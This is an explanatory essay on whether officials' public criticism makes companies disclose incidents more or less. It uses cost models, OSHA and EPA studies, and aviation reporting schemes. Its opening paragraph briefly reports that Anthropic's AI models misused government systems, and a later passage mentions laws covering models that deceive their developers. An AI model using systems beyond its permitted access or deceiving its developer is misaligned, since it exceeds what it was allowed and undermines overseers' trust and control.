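# How Public Criticism by Safety Officials Affects Companies' Disclosure of Incidents

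## How could an official's words change what a company discloses?

A company discloses an incident when it tells a government body, its peers or the public that something it makes or runs has gone wrong. Airlines, drug makers, hospitals, chemical plants and AI developers all disclose some incidents, partly because the law requires it and partly by choice. Officials often comment publicly on these disclosures, and some of their comments criticize a company by name. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed a recent example in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. In that statement, dated 9 October 2026, White House officials combined facts, criticism and demands in response to a disclosure by the AI developer Anthropic, whose models had misused government systems.

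Officials have good reasons to speak publicly. People need to know when a faulty product endangers them, and a company that hid the fault may deserve blame. But officials also depend on companies for much of their information, so it matters whether public criticism leads the next company to disclose less, disclose more, or only word its disclosures more carefully.

### What companies disclose, and to whom

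An incident is an event in which a product, system or operation caused harm or broke a safety or security limit, and a near miss is one that could have become an incident but did not. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a handbook on reporting systems, gives an example from the Scottish railways in which a driver overshot a platform by one and a half coach lengths after the wheels slipped, perhaps on a dirty rail. Nobody was hurt.

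Definitions of "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat near misses as one kind of incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's AI Act also covers mainly harm that has already happened, whereas California's SB 53 extends to some cases where a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe without yet hurting anyone. These differences matter because a company that can place an event outside the definition may lawfully keep it to itself.

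Companies also have the most discretion over whether to disclose near misses. These are common, and outsiders rarely see them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) examines a French chemical plant that had failed to report two production incidents. It observes that many such events make "neither loud bang nor smoke", so regulators depend almost wholly on the company to tell them. Sometimes unreported incidents come to light only after a disaster. Eight similar incidents had occurred at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 disaster there. Three of them went unreported, and the company investigated two.

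A company can disclose an incident to a government body in confidence, to its peers, or to the public, and it may give each a different version. Boeing exchanges data on maintenance problems with the airlines that fly its aircraft, and passengers will never read most of it. Confidential disclosure lets a company describe a failure without giving that description to its customers, its competitors and anyone who might sue it. An official who then criticises the company based on that confidential account in effect makes part of it public.

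Mandatory incident reports usually cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and usually go to a regulator. Voluntary reporting covers the near misses and minor faults that a mandate would miss. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites European aviation law, which combines both kinds of reporting with just culture. Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations.

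The effect of an official's words also depends on whether the reporter is an employee or the company itself. Wei and Heim name fear of being identified, and of the reprisals or loss of reputation that might follow, as a primary reason individuals stay silent, and they note that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Companies worry more about lawsuits, penalties and rivals. Etienne separates internal reports, which go from operators to managers, from external reports, which go from the organisation to outsiders. External reports depend on internal ones, since a company cannot disclose what its managers never heard. Public criticism of a company reaches its executives and lawyers directly. Its effect on a technician with something to report is harder to guess, and it might even encourage the technician if it accuses managers of hiding things.

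### What officials say

Official statements come in four kinds. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital pump has been giving some patients too much of a drug.

- A factual update tells people what has happened and what officials are doing: the agency has received twelve reports and is examining three pumps.
- A product warning tells people what to avoid: hospitals should stop using this model for now.
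- Criticism of conduct finds fault with how the company behaved: the maker knew in March and told nobody until June.
- The announcement of a penalty gives the consequence: the agency has fined the maker.

Warnings, penalties and criticism of conduct put different pressures on a company. A warning can reduce sales even if the company reported the fault at once and behaved well throughout. A penalty has a definite size, and the company can usually appeal. The harm from criticism of conduct has no definite size, and its effect on disclosure depends largely on which conduct the official criticizes. If the official criticizes a pump's design, and knows about the design only because the maker volunteered the information, the maker is worse off for having been open. If the official criticizes the maker for keeping the problem quiet for three months, the maker is worse off for having stayed silent.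 Newspapers would report both as an official attacking a company, but other companies could reasonably learn to disclose less from the first case and to report sooner from the second.

In practice, officials mix the four in a single statement, which makes their separate effects hard to study. If reports rise or fall after a statement that contained a warning, a rebuke and a threat, researchers cannot tell from the timing alone which of them caused the change.

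### Who is speaking

An investigator such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends safety changes, but cannot punish. Wei and Heim attribute companies' greater readiness to cooperate with the NTSB to its lack of regulatory authority, its insulation from politics and its practice of letting outside parties join investigations, which gives them access to the findings. The NTSB does have some role in enforcement, since it hears appeals in cases over the certificates of pilots and mariners, but it does not fine the companies it criticises. Their trouble comes from others who read the criticism, including customers, claimants' lawyers and the regulator.

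A regulator makes or enforces rules and can impose penalties, so its words imply a threat even when it doesn't state one. Most of its actions are much milder than the harshest it could take. In the French system that Etienne describes, the authorities normally issue a notice to act before any sanction, and in 2007 they issued 3,490 such notices and closed 41 establishments. French inspectors also can't impose sanctions themselves. They propose them to the préfet, the senior state official in each département, and companies sometimes approach the préfet directly to argue for a lighter penalty. A harsh remark from an inspector therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a harsh outcome, and experienced companies will know this.

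An agency that receives many reports of failures may look as though it has been failing too, and Wei and Heim suggest that this can discourage regulators from asking for reports. Bodies with no regulatory role face less of this pressure. Concern for its reputation could plausibly also affect what a regulator says in public, because blaming a company for late disclosure helps explain why the agency did not act sooner.

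Ministers, and their American counterparts in the cabinet and the White House, answer to voters or to the leader who appointed them. They seldom determine the cause of an incident, and often someone else has the power to fine the company, but they can propose laws, direct departments and draw public attention. They are also under pressure to speak within hours, while investigators are still collecting evidence. A company may reasonably treat a minister's criticism as a forecast of future rules rather than a finding about what happened.

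### Two expectations

One expectation is that criticism will have a chilling effect, making reports fewer, slower or less candid because those who report fear the consequences. Etienne recounts that several British companies told the country's Health and Safety Commission they were wary of getting regulators "on their back" if they complied with reporting rules, and of losing out when bidding for contracts. Their testimony is useful evidence of motive, but it doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

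The rival expectation is stimulated reporting, in which publicity increases reports without any rise in incidents. The clearest account comes from public health. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) expect that in an outbreak year with intense media coverage, a larger share of sick people will see a doctor and a larger share of those cases will enter the official figures. An official who denounces a product could have the same effect on its users. Some would recognise a problem they had ignored, and others would learn that there is somewhere to report it.

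The desire to avoid scrutiny can lead companies either to disclose incidents or to keep quiet about them. Etienne reviews studies of a US Environmental Protection Agency scheme that rewards companies for reporting their own violations. The studies found that companies seemed to come forward to build trust and get less attention from inspectors, though most of what they reported was minor. The British companies kept quiet, or were tempted to, for much the same reason. The effect of criticism on disclosure may therefore depend less on how much a company dislikes scrutiny than on whether it thinks disclosure will bring more scrutiny or less.

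The two effects can occur together. Publicity can bring in reports from patients, users and employees while the company's lawyers become more cautious about what it discloses. Things other than the number of reports can also change.

An official's criticism could also change when a company reports. The company may report the same event later, after more internal review, or earlier, to avoid an accusation of delay. It can also become less candid, describing less fully what failed, who knew and when, while still filing every required form on time. Wei and Heim describe how unclear rules about which documents to hand over let manufacturers in the American car industry answer the safety regulator's requests in misleading and confusing language.

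An official's criticism can also change the legal form of a company's disclosures. A company that used to volunteer a frank account may switch to the shortest filing the law accepts, or decide that the law does not require one. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies did not report even breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Such changes do not necessarily reduce the number of reports from companies that were already filing the minimum.

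### Why counts mislead

The number of reports is what most people look at, because it is easy to get. It is the product of three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Gibbons and colleagues work through a version of this for infections. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor and 55% of those cases get reported, then multiplying the three rates shows that only about 30% of infections reach the national statistics. At that rate, 1,000 reports represent roughly 3,300 infections.

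Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents in a year. Staff detect 50% of them, and the company reports 40% of those, or 200. Then an official criticises the company in public. Managers order better monitoring, which raises detection to 80%, but they also become more guarded and report only 30% of what they find. The number of reports rises to 240, even though the share of detected incidents the company reports has fallen by a quarter. At that lower reporting rate, the total rises whenever detection exceeds about 67%. The table shows two other outcomes.

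| | Incidents | Share detected | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the criticism | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 200 |
| Better detection, less willingness | 1,000 | 80% | 30% | 240 |
| Less willingness only | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 150 |
| Fewer incidents, nothing else changed | 750 | 50% | 40% | 150 |

The last two rows have the same total, but in one the company has become more secretive, and in the other it has fixed part of the problem. An official who saw only the total couldn't tell which had happened, and might praise a company that had become more secretive.

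Incident figures mislead often enough that their publishers attach warnings. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) cautions that its figures measure events that staff recorded, not events that occurred, and that a low rate may reflect under-recording. Rates at acute hospital trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, a spread that differences in safety alone are unlikely to explain. Full Fact's *NHS safety* (2014) recounts how the *Daily Mail* mistook an 8.9% rise in NHS incident reports for a rise in the number of patients whom staff had misdiagnosed or given the wrong drugs.

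A change of software can also change the number of incidents recorded. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) covers the replacement of the health service's old national recording system with a new one. Monthly records of fatal incidents rose 128%, from an average of 558 to 1,273, while records of harmless incidents rose 3.4%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Its other explanations include that the old system involved a check on the stated degree of harm before the data became available, and that staff were still learning to use the new one. If a minister had criticised hospitals in the month of the switch, a before-and-after comparison would have seemed to show that the criticism greatly increased reporting.

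Another weakness of AI incident counts is that many come from press reports, not from companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one such source, the AI Incident Database, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they had no linear relation. It remained weak after allowing for delays in press coverage. An increase in database entries after an official's rebuke would therefore be poor evidence of what companies had decided to disclose.

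## When does it pay a company to disclose?

Since counts reveal so little about what companies have decided, it helps to work through the decision directly. Suppose a company has had an incident that nobody outside it knows about, and the law doesn't clearly oblige it to tell anyone. Disclosing would cost it something in lost sales, staff time and perhaps a fine. Call that cost D. Staying silent costs nothing as long as the incident stays hidden, but an inspection, a leak or a second accident might expose it, and then the company would pay H. If q is the chance of exposure, a company that minimises its expected costs will disclose when

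D < q × H

If disclosing an incident costs a company D = $10 million, and hiding it costs H = $40 million with probability q = 0.3 of it coming out, then silence costs 0.3 × 40 = $12 million on average. The company therefore discloses, saving an average of $2 million. Because q can't exceed 1, a company will volunteer an incident only if H is larger than D. H could be larger because the incident may have harmed more people by the time it comes out, and customers may resent the deception as well as the fault.

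### Criticism that costs the same either way

Now suppose an official publicly criticises every company known to have had such an incident, and the criticism costs the company 4 whether it disclosed the incident or somebody else exposed it. Disclosure now costs 14, while silence has an expected cost of 0.3 × 44 = 13.2, so the company keeps quiet.

The criticism looks even-handed, but a company that discloses pays for it with certainty, while a silent company pays only if the incident comes out. If criticism costs s, the margin in favour of disclosure changes from qH − D to

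q(H + s) − (D + s) = qH − D − s(1 − q)

Equal criticism therefore reduces the advantage of disclosing by s × (1 − q), unless exposure is certain. Here the reduction is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so disclosing goes from 2 better than concealing to 0.8 worse.

The loss is largest for incidents that are easy to hide. For a near miss with a 5% chance of exposure, the company loses 3.8 of the 4. An explosion that the whole town heard has a q close to 1, so criticism hardly affects whether the company admits to it. British experience fits the general idea that exposure matters. Etienne cites two reviews which found that employers under-reported most events except deaths, and a death at work is hard to conceal.

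The example is limited in two ways. First, it starts close to break-even. If H were 100, the company would disclose with or without the criticism, so the effect on an industry depends on how many companies are close to break-even, which nobody knows. Second, criticism can itself change q. Publicity may prompt an employee or a customer to speak up, and in this example a rise in q from 30% to 32% is enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice again.

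### Criticism of concealment

Officials can also criticise companies that conceal incidents more harshly than those that disclose them. Suppose criticism still costs a company 4 if it discloses, but costs it 20 if an official discovers that it concealed an incident. Silence now costs 0.3 × 60 = 18 and disclosure still costs 14, so the company discloses. The difference of 4 is larger than it was without any criticism.

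| Officials' criticism | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | Discloses |
| Costs 4 either way | 14 | 13.2 | Stays silent |
| Costs 4 after disclosure, 20 after concealment | 14 | 18 | Discloses |
| Costs 20 after concealment only | 10 | 18 | Discloses |

Criticism strengthens the case for disclosure overall only if it harms a company that conceals an incident more than 1/q times as much as one that discloses it, where q is the chance that a concealed incident is exposed. That means more than 3.3 times as much if q is 0.3, and more than 20 times as much if q is 0.05. It is doubtful that an official's criticism could be harsh enough to meet the second threshold. For well-hidden near misses, officials probably have more to gain from sparing companies that come forward, or from making exposure more likely, than from denouncing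 the few concealers they catch.

### Why silence can be bad news

So far, silence has not hurt a company until somebody exposes the incident. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why it may hurt the company even before that. Suppose ten companies make the same kind of machine and had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 incidents last year. Customers know this range but not which company had how many. If no company publishes its number, customers expect 4.5 incidents from each, so every company with four or fewer gains by publishing. Once those five publish, customers can work out that the silent companies average 7, so the companies with five and six incidents publish as well. Then the company with seven gains by publishing, and after it the one with eight. Only the worst company is left, and customers can tell that it had nine incidents even if it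 publishes nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling, in which each company discloses to avoid being taken for a worse one, would make official pressure almost unnecessary, but it depends on disclosure not harming the company. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure does harm the company, the process stops early. Suppose ten companies have had from zero to nine incidents, one company at each number, and publishing hurts a company as much as two extra incidents would. The companies with four or fewer still publish. The company with five gains nothing by publishing, because customers would treat it as if it had seven, which is what they already expect of a silent company, so it and the four companies with more incidents stay silent. If officials then criticise those who publish, and the harm rises to the equivalent of three incidents, the companies with three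 and four also stop publishing, leaving seven of the ten silent. Customers now expect six incidents from a silent company instead of seven, because the silent group includes some safer companies.

Ronald Dye identified another obstacle in 1985: outsiders often can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose 10 of 100 companies had a near miss last year and none of them mentions it. Customers can only assume that each company has a 10% chance of hiding one, and the other 90 can't easily prove they had none. Requiring every company to report its near misses regularly, even when there were none, would make them harder to hide, because a missing report would stand out. But a company could still lie and report zero, or report zero honestly because its poor monitoring missed the incident.

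### Lower penalties for companies that report

A regulator that wants more reports can lower D by charging a smaller penalty to companies that come forward. This leniency need not make companies careless, as Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* by adding self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement.

Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator catches 30% of violators, so a company that breaks the rule expects to pay 30 on average. If the regulator offers a fine of 29 to any violator that reports itself, a company that has broken the rule does slightly better by reporting. Companies have nearly as much reason to be careful as before, because a violation now costs them 29 instead of an expected 30. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from such schemes. The regulator saves the expense of finding the violators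 who report, and companies bear less risk, because a certain, modest fine replaces the risk of a large one.

Public criticism can upset this arrangement if the fines don't account for it. Suppose a rebuke hurts a violator as much as a fine of 10, whether it reported itself or was caught. A violator that reports now expects to lose 39, and one that stays silent expects to lose 0.3 × 110 = 33, so violators stop reporting. To bring the reports back, the regulator would have to cut the fine for self-reporters to below 23. It could do this without weakening deterrence, since the rebuke is also a punishment, but it would need to know roughly how much the rebuke hurts and that one was coming. It is unlikely to know that a rebuke is coming if a minister is the one speaking.

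Several parties, such as a manufacturer and its supplier, often know about the same incident, and any of them could report it first. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier ran a laboratory experiment in which members of a group had caused harm together and those who cooperated early received smaller sanctions. The participants raced to report. A company in that position can't treat q as fixed, because its silence gives another party a chance to report first.

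### What the model leaves out

The model treats a company as one person who already knows about the incident, but a real company is made up of employees it can't fully control. An engineer who finds a fault may blow the whistle if managers ignore it, and a court may later compel even a loyal employee to testify. Each additional person who knows about the incident probably raises q. Managers who want to keep q low therefore have a reason to limit who in the company knows, which also makes the fault harder to fix.

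Lawsuits make the cost of disclosing an incident hard to estimate in advance. Claimants may use a company's frank report to a regulator as evidence against it, along with the internal investigation that preceded the report. A cautious company may therefore investigate less and find fewer incidents to disclose.

Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) summarises a study that gives some evidence of how large D can be. The study covered investigations that the US Securities and Exchange Commission opened between 2002 and 2005. Companies that chose to reveal they were under investigation saw their share prices fall and often lost their chief executives, even when the Commission took no action against them. These companies may have differed from those that didn't disclose, so disclosure may not have caused all of the damage. Still, a board that knew of this pattern would hesitate to disclose.

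When a company deals repeatedly with the same regulator, D can fall if an admission this year leads to fewer inspections later, or rise if the regulator treats the admission as a reason to look harder. Companies learn which to expect partly by watching how officials treat others, so one rebuke can affect many later decisions by companies it didn't target.

Finally, managers' decisions depend on more than q times H. According to the research Etienne reviews, compliance depends partly on industry norms, peer pressure, leadership and power struggles inside firms. Some managers see a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened, and never consider reporting it. The model is therefore more useful for working out whether a change encourages or discourages disclosure than for predicting what a particular company will do.

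### When a regulator named violators

The best measurements of how companies respond to official criticism come from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules, adopted a national policy of issuing press releases about its largest fines. Its director, David Michaels, called this "regulation by shaming". The releases often criticised employers' conduct as well as listing faults. The working paper *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) gives an early example, in which OSHA fined a Georgia poultry plant $73,275 and issued a release that began by suggesting the plant was not committed to protecting its workers. A Cato Institute article opposing the practice quotes another release, in which Michaels said an employer's action "shows a complete disregard for worker safety".

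The published study, Johnson (2020), *Regulation by Shaming*, uses the cutoffs in OSHA's press release policy. Regional offices were supposed to issue a release when a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and the agency told its staff about these cutoffs but not the public. A workplace fined $39,000 had probably behaved about as badly as one fined $41,000, but the second was considerably more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Comparing cases just above and below a cutoff, which is called a regression discontinuity design, separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine, since the fine was nearly the same on both sides.

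Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers were most likely to have seen the coverage. Across 9,761 inspections, workplaces near those fined just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3 in the comparison group. But offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of a press release, about 1.68 fewer violations, or 73%. The true effect could be much smaller, because the standard error is 0.64 and the 95% range runs from roughly 0.4 fewer violations to a reduction larger than the comparison group's average of 2.3.

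The effect faded with distance but didn't disappear. Among workplaces within 50 kilometres, a press release led to 0.66 fewer violations. Johnson estimates in the published paper that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. For the 2017 version, Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs, at fine amounts where OSHA's practice didn't change, and found no effect. This makes it unlikely that something else about larger fines explains the result.

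Employees seem to be the main reason companies cared. Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations where unions were common and had no detectable effect where they were rare. Violations of the rules featured in the publicised case fell no more than violations of other rules, which suggests that managers were not just learning what inspectors were looking for. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Johnson reported that company lawyers had told OSHA's former director that their clients feared the press releases more than the fines. This account is third-hand but consistent with these findings.

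Johnson measured compliance and injuries, not willingness to disclose. OSHA's inspectors had found the violations themselves, so the press releases criticised companies for being unsafe, not for anything they had volunteered. The study is still relevant to disclosure because companies reacted strongly to criticism of other companies and changed the kind of conduct that officials had criticised. It can't show whether they would react as strongly to criticism of how they disclose.

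The injury result is harder to interpret than the result on violations. Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. In the 2017 version, a fine above the cutoff led to 0.13 fewer of these inspections among neighbouring workplaces over three years, or 47% of the comparison group's average. Employers must report such accidents to OSHA, and their reports are one of the main ways it learns of them, so the count would also have fallen if publicity had made employers more secretive. A real improvement in safety is the more likely explanation, because deaths are hard to hide and violations also fell at inspections OSHA had planned in advance, which don't depend on accident reports. But the injury figures can't rule out that some employers reported less.

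### When companies reported themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run something close to the Kaplow and Shavell scheme, called the Audit Policy. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes how it works. If a facility promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy doesn't cover violations that are similar to others at the same facility in recent years, caused serious harm, or might have posed an imminent and substantial danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to file paperwork on toxic emissions, while others had shipped hazardous waste to places that weren't allowed to take it or had never installed legally required pollution controls.

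A lower penalty alone did not seem to bring companies forward. An earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out in a campaign that combined leniency with a threat. In one such campaign, the EPA sent small steel mills a letter inviting them to disclose violations under the Audit Policy before the agency and the states stepped up inspections. In the model's terms, the letter lowered D and warned that q would soon rise.

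Regulators also gave less scrutiny to some companies that came forward, which the policy hadn't promised. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined enforcement of the Clean Air Act and found this "inspection holiday", as they call it, among disclosing facilities with clean past records. Those facilities also went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. There was no good evidence of either change among facilities with poor records. The simple model omits this kind of repeated dealing, which can offset criticism. If an inspection holiday is worth 3 to the company in the earlier example, then even with criticism at 4 either way, disclosure costs 11 and silence 13.2, so the company comes forward.

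An EPA official told Toffel and Short that the agency had to avoid the impression that it was "picking on companies who participate in the Audit Policy". The remark is evidence that the agency feared discouraging companies from disclosing violations, but not that it had discouraged any.

Unlike some other studies, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but whose violations had come to light anyway. This choice of comparison group may partly explain why the result differs. Inspections are one of the main ways violations come to light, so the second group may have been inspected unusually often, which would hide any tendency for inspections to prompt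 disclosure. The study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies used it more to disclose failures to report than to disclose serious breaches of emission limits or permits. Encouraging results from the Audit Policy may therefore not extend to the incidents that officials most want to hear about.

Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, of which 170 voluntarily restated their earnings, meaning that they corrected accounts they had already published. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions by regulators. The model may explain why these results differ from Short and Toffel's. EPA inspections made exposure more likely, while the Audit Policy spared companies that confessed. A sanction that companies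 expect even if they confess raises D as well as H, so it discourages disclosure in the same way as criticism that does a company equal harm whether or not it discloses. This explanation is only a guess, because neither study tested it, but it would also explain why pressure from peers worked better, if peers were more forgiving than regulators of a company that corrected its own mistakes.

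## Why do pilots and airlines report their own mistakes?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its pilots misunderstood air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) recounts that the United pilots told their company but had no way of warning other airlines.

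The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an aircraft owners' and pilots' association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, but NASA, the space agency, can't. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, and the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on strong immunity for those who reported. By 2017 the new programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, had received over 1.3 million reports. Because the recipient and the immunity changed together, we can't tell from the comparison with 1975 which mattered more.

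### How NASA handles a report

Suppose a first officer mishears an instruction, climbs 1,000 feet above the assigned altitude without hurting anyone, and reports the mistake to NASA. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA analyses the report and removes identifying details before sharing its findings with the FAA and the public. According to the flying website Boldmethod, NASA returns the top strip of the form, which identifies the reporter, as proof that the pilot reported, and destroys the original. NASA also removes company names (NASA, 2017), so an official who reads the published report can't use it to criticise the airline by name.

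The strip helps the pilot if the FAA learns of the error another way, such as from radar recordings. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or errors that reveal a lack of competence. NASA also doesn't de-identify reports of criminal activity, according to *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a Swedish master's thesis on Dutch aviation.

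In the disclosure model, a report to NASA has little downside for the pilot and reduces H, the harm from being found out, so it is most useful for errors that the FAA might discover anyway. Houtman's interviews in the Netherlands, where the rules differ, are consistent with this. Pilots and controllers there reported incidents that flight recorders or air traffic systems would reveal, and were less likely to report others.

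The system is cheap to run. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives an older estimate of about $3 million a year for 30,000 reports, or about $100 each. But airlines can easily ignore the system because of the same distance that makes it safe for pilots. *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, notes that some FAA and airline staff had never seen one of the system's reports or alert bulletins.

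### Programmes that include the employer

An airline can't easily fix its procedures using a report that doesn't name the airline. Many American airlines therefore also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review employees' reports together and try to agree on what to do. The FAA and the employer generally don't punish an employee who reports an honest mistake.

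FAA officials and some airlines have called these programmes "the crown jewel of voluntary safety programs", but Russell Mills's 2011 dissertation, which NLR quotes, found weaknesses. Some committees lacked the authority to make an airline change anything, and held back recommendations until they had enough similar reports or a high-profile event occurred. The FAA had no direct access to the reports, which made national patterns harder to find.

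Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation before the FAA finds out, and corrects the cause, can normally expect a letter instead of a fine. The program is similar to the EPA's Audit Policy, and it is closer to corporate disclosure than any program NASA runs.

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain kinds of safety event, protects them when they do, and requires their employers to adopt internal rules guaranteeing a just culture. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), a mistake counts as honest under the regulation if the person's behaviour was appropriate to their training and experience.

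Somebody still has to decide which mistakes were honest. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) recommends a substitution test, in which investigators ask whether another person with the same training and experience might have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate. The psychologist James Reason estimates in the foreword that organisations using such methods judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. Lawyers may judge the same action differently, though. Houtman describes a tail strike, in which an aircraft's tail hits the runway. Prosecutors considered the pilot grossly negligent, although people in aviation thought the pilot had behaved normally.

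In the Netherlands, prosecutors can't see the reports sent to the aviation authority's reporting bureau, which alerts them only when it suspects intent or gross negligence. *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture* (van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh, 2023), written by two members of the prosecution service, describes a case that shows the drawback. A 77-year-old private pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft carrying 11 people. The bureau saw no gross negligence in the report and didn't pass it on, and the aviation authority saw no way to intervene. Prosecutors learned of the near miss more than a year later, after a second report, about a dangerous landing.

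The Dutch protection is also weaker for companies than for people. According to the *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, the instruction to Dutch prosecutors rules out prosecuting "natural persons" for honest mistakes that come to light only through their reports. Prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, but they can use it against others, which could in principle include the employer. In practice they rarely prosecute airlines or air traffic control, according to van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh, and most of their cases in commercial aviation involve pilots or crew who had been drinking.

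### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Aircraft operators criticized the authority, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it additional information. Christensen (2007), a director at the authority, says in *Learning from Incidents* that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The figure appears on a slide without the underlying counts.

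In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case. The resulting law came into force in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory and promised that the authority would keep reports confidential and that nobody would be punished on the basis of their own report. People had this immunity only if they reported within 72 hours, and it did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol. Breaching the confidentiality was an offence, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains.

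Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's own paper for other governments, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), which gives a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007. But the starting point may have been unusually low. If reports about flight operations had also halved after 1996 and stayed at that level, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only 88% of their earlier level.

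In the first year under the new law, Danish air traffic controllers reported roughly three times as many losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. They had reported 15 the year before, and the Global Aviation Information Network gives 40 to 50 for the first year of the new system. The apparent 65-fold increase from 15 reports to 980 is misleading because the 980 covered many kinds of event, while the 15 were all losses of separation.

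Even a tripling of reports doesn't show that protection alone made controllers more willing to report. The law also made it illegal not to report, and the air traffic service ran an extensive briefing campaign and gave feedback to those who reported. A campaign alone can raise the number of reports. After the authority campaigned in autumn 2002 about aircraft entering runways without permission, reports of such entries in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006.

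### The Dutch controllers

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, controllers cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta pilots saw it in time and stopped. Prosecutors charged three controllers with endangering people or property. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) reports that the first court acquitted one and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. An appeal court later found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

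CANSO's guide gives the number of incidents reported each year in which air traffic control was at fault:

| Year | Reports | Court proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | First trial (probable date) |
| 2001 | 36 | |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court convicts all three in November |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

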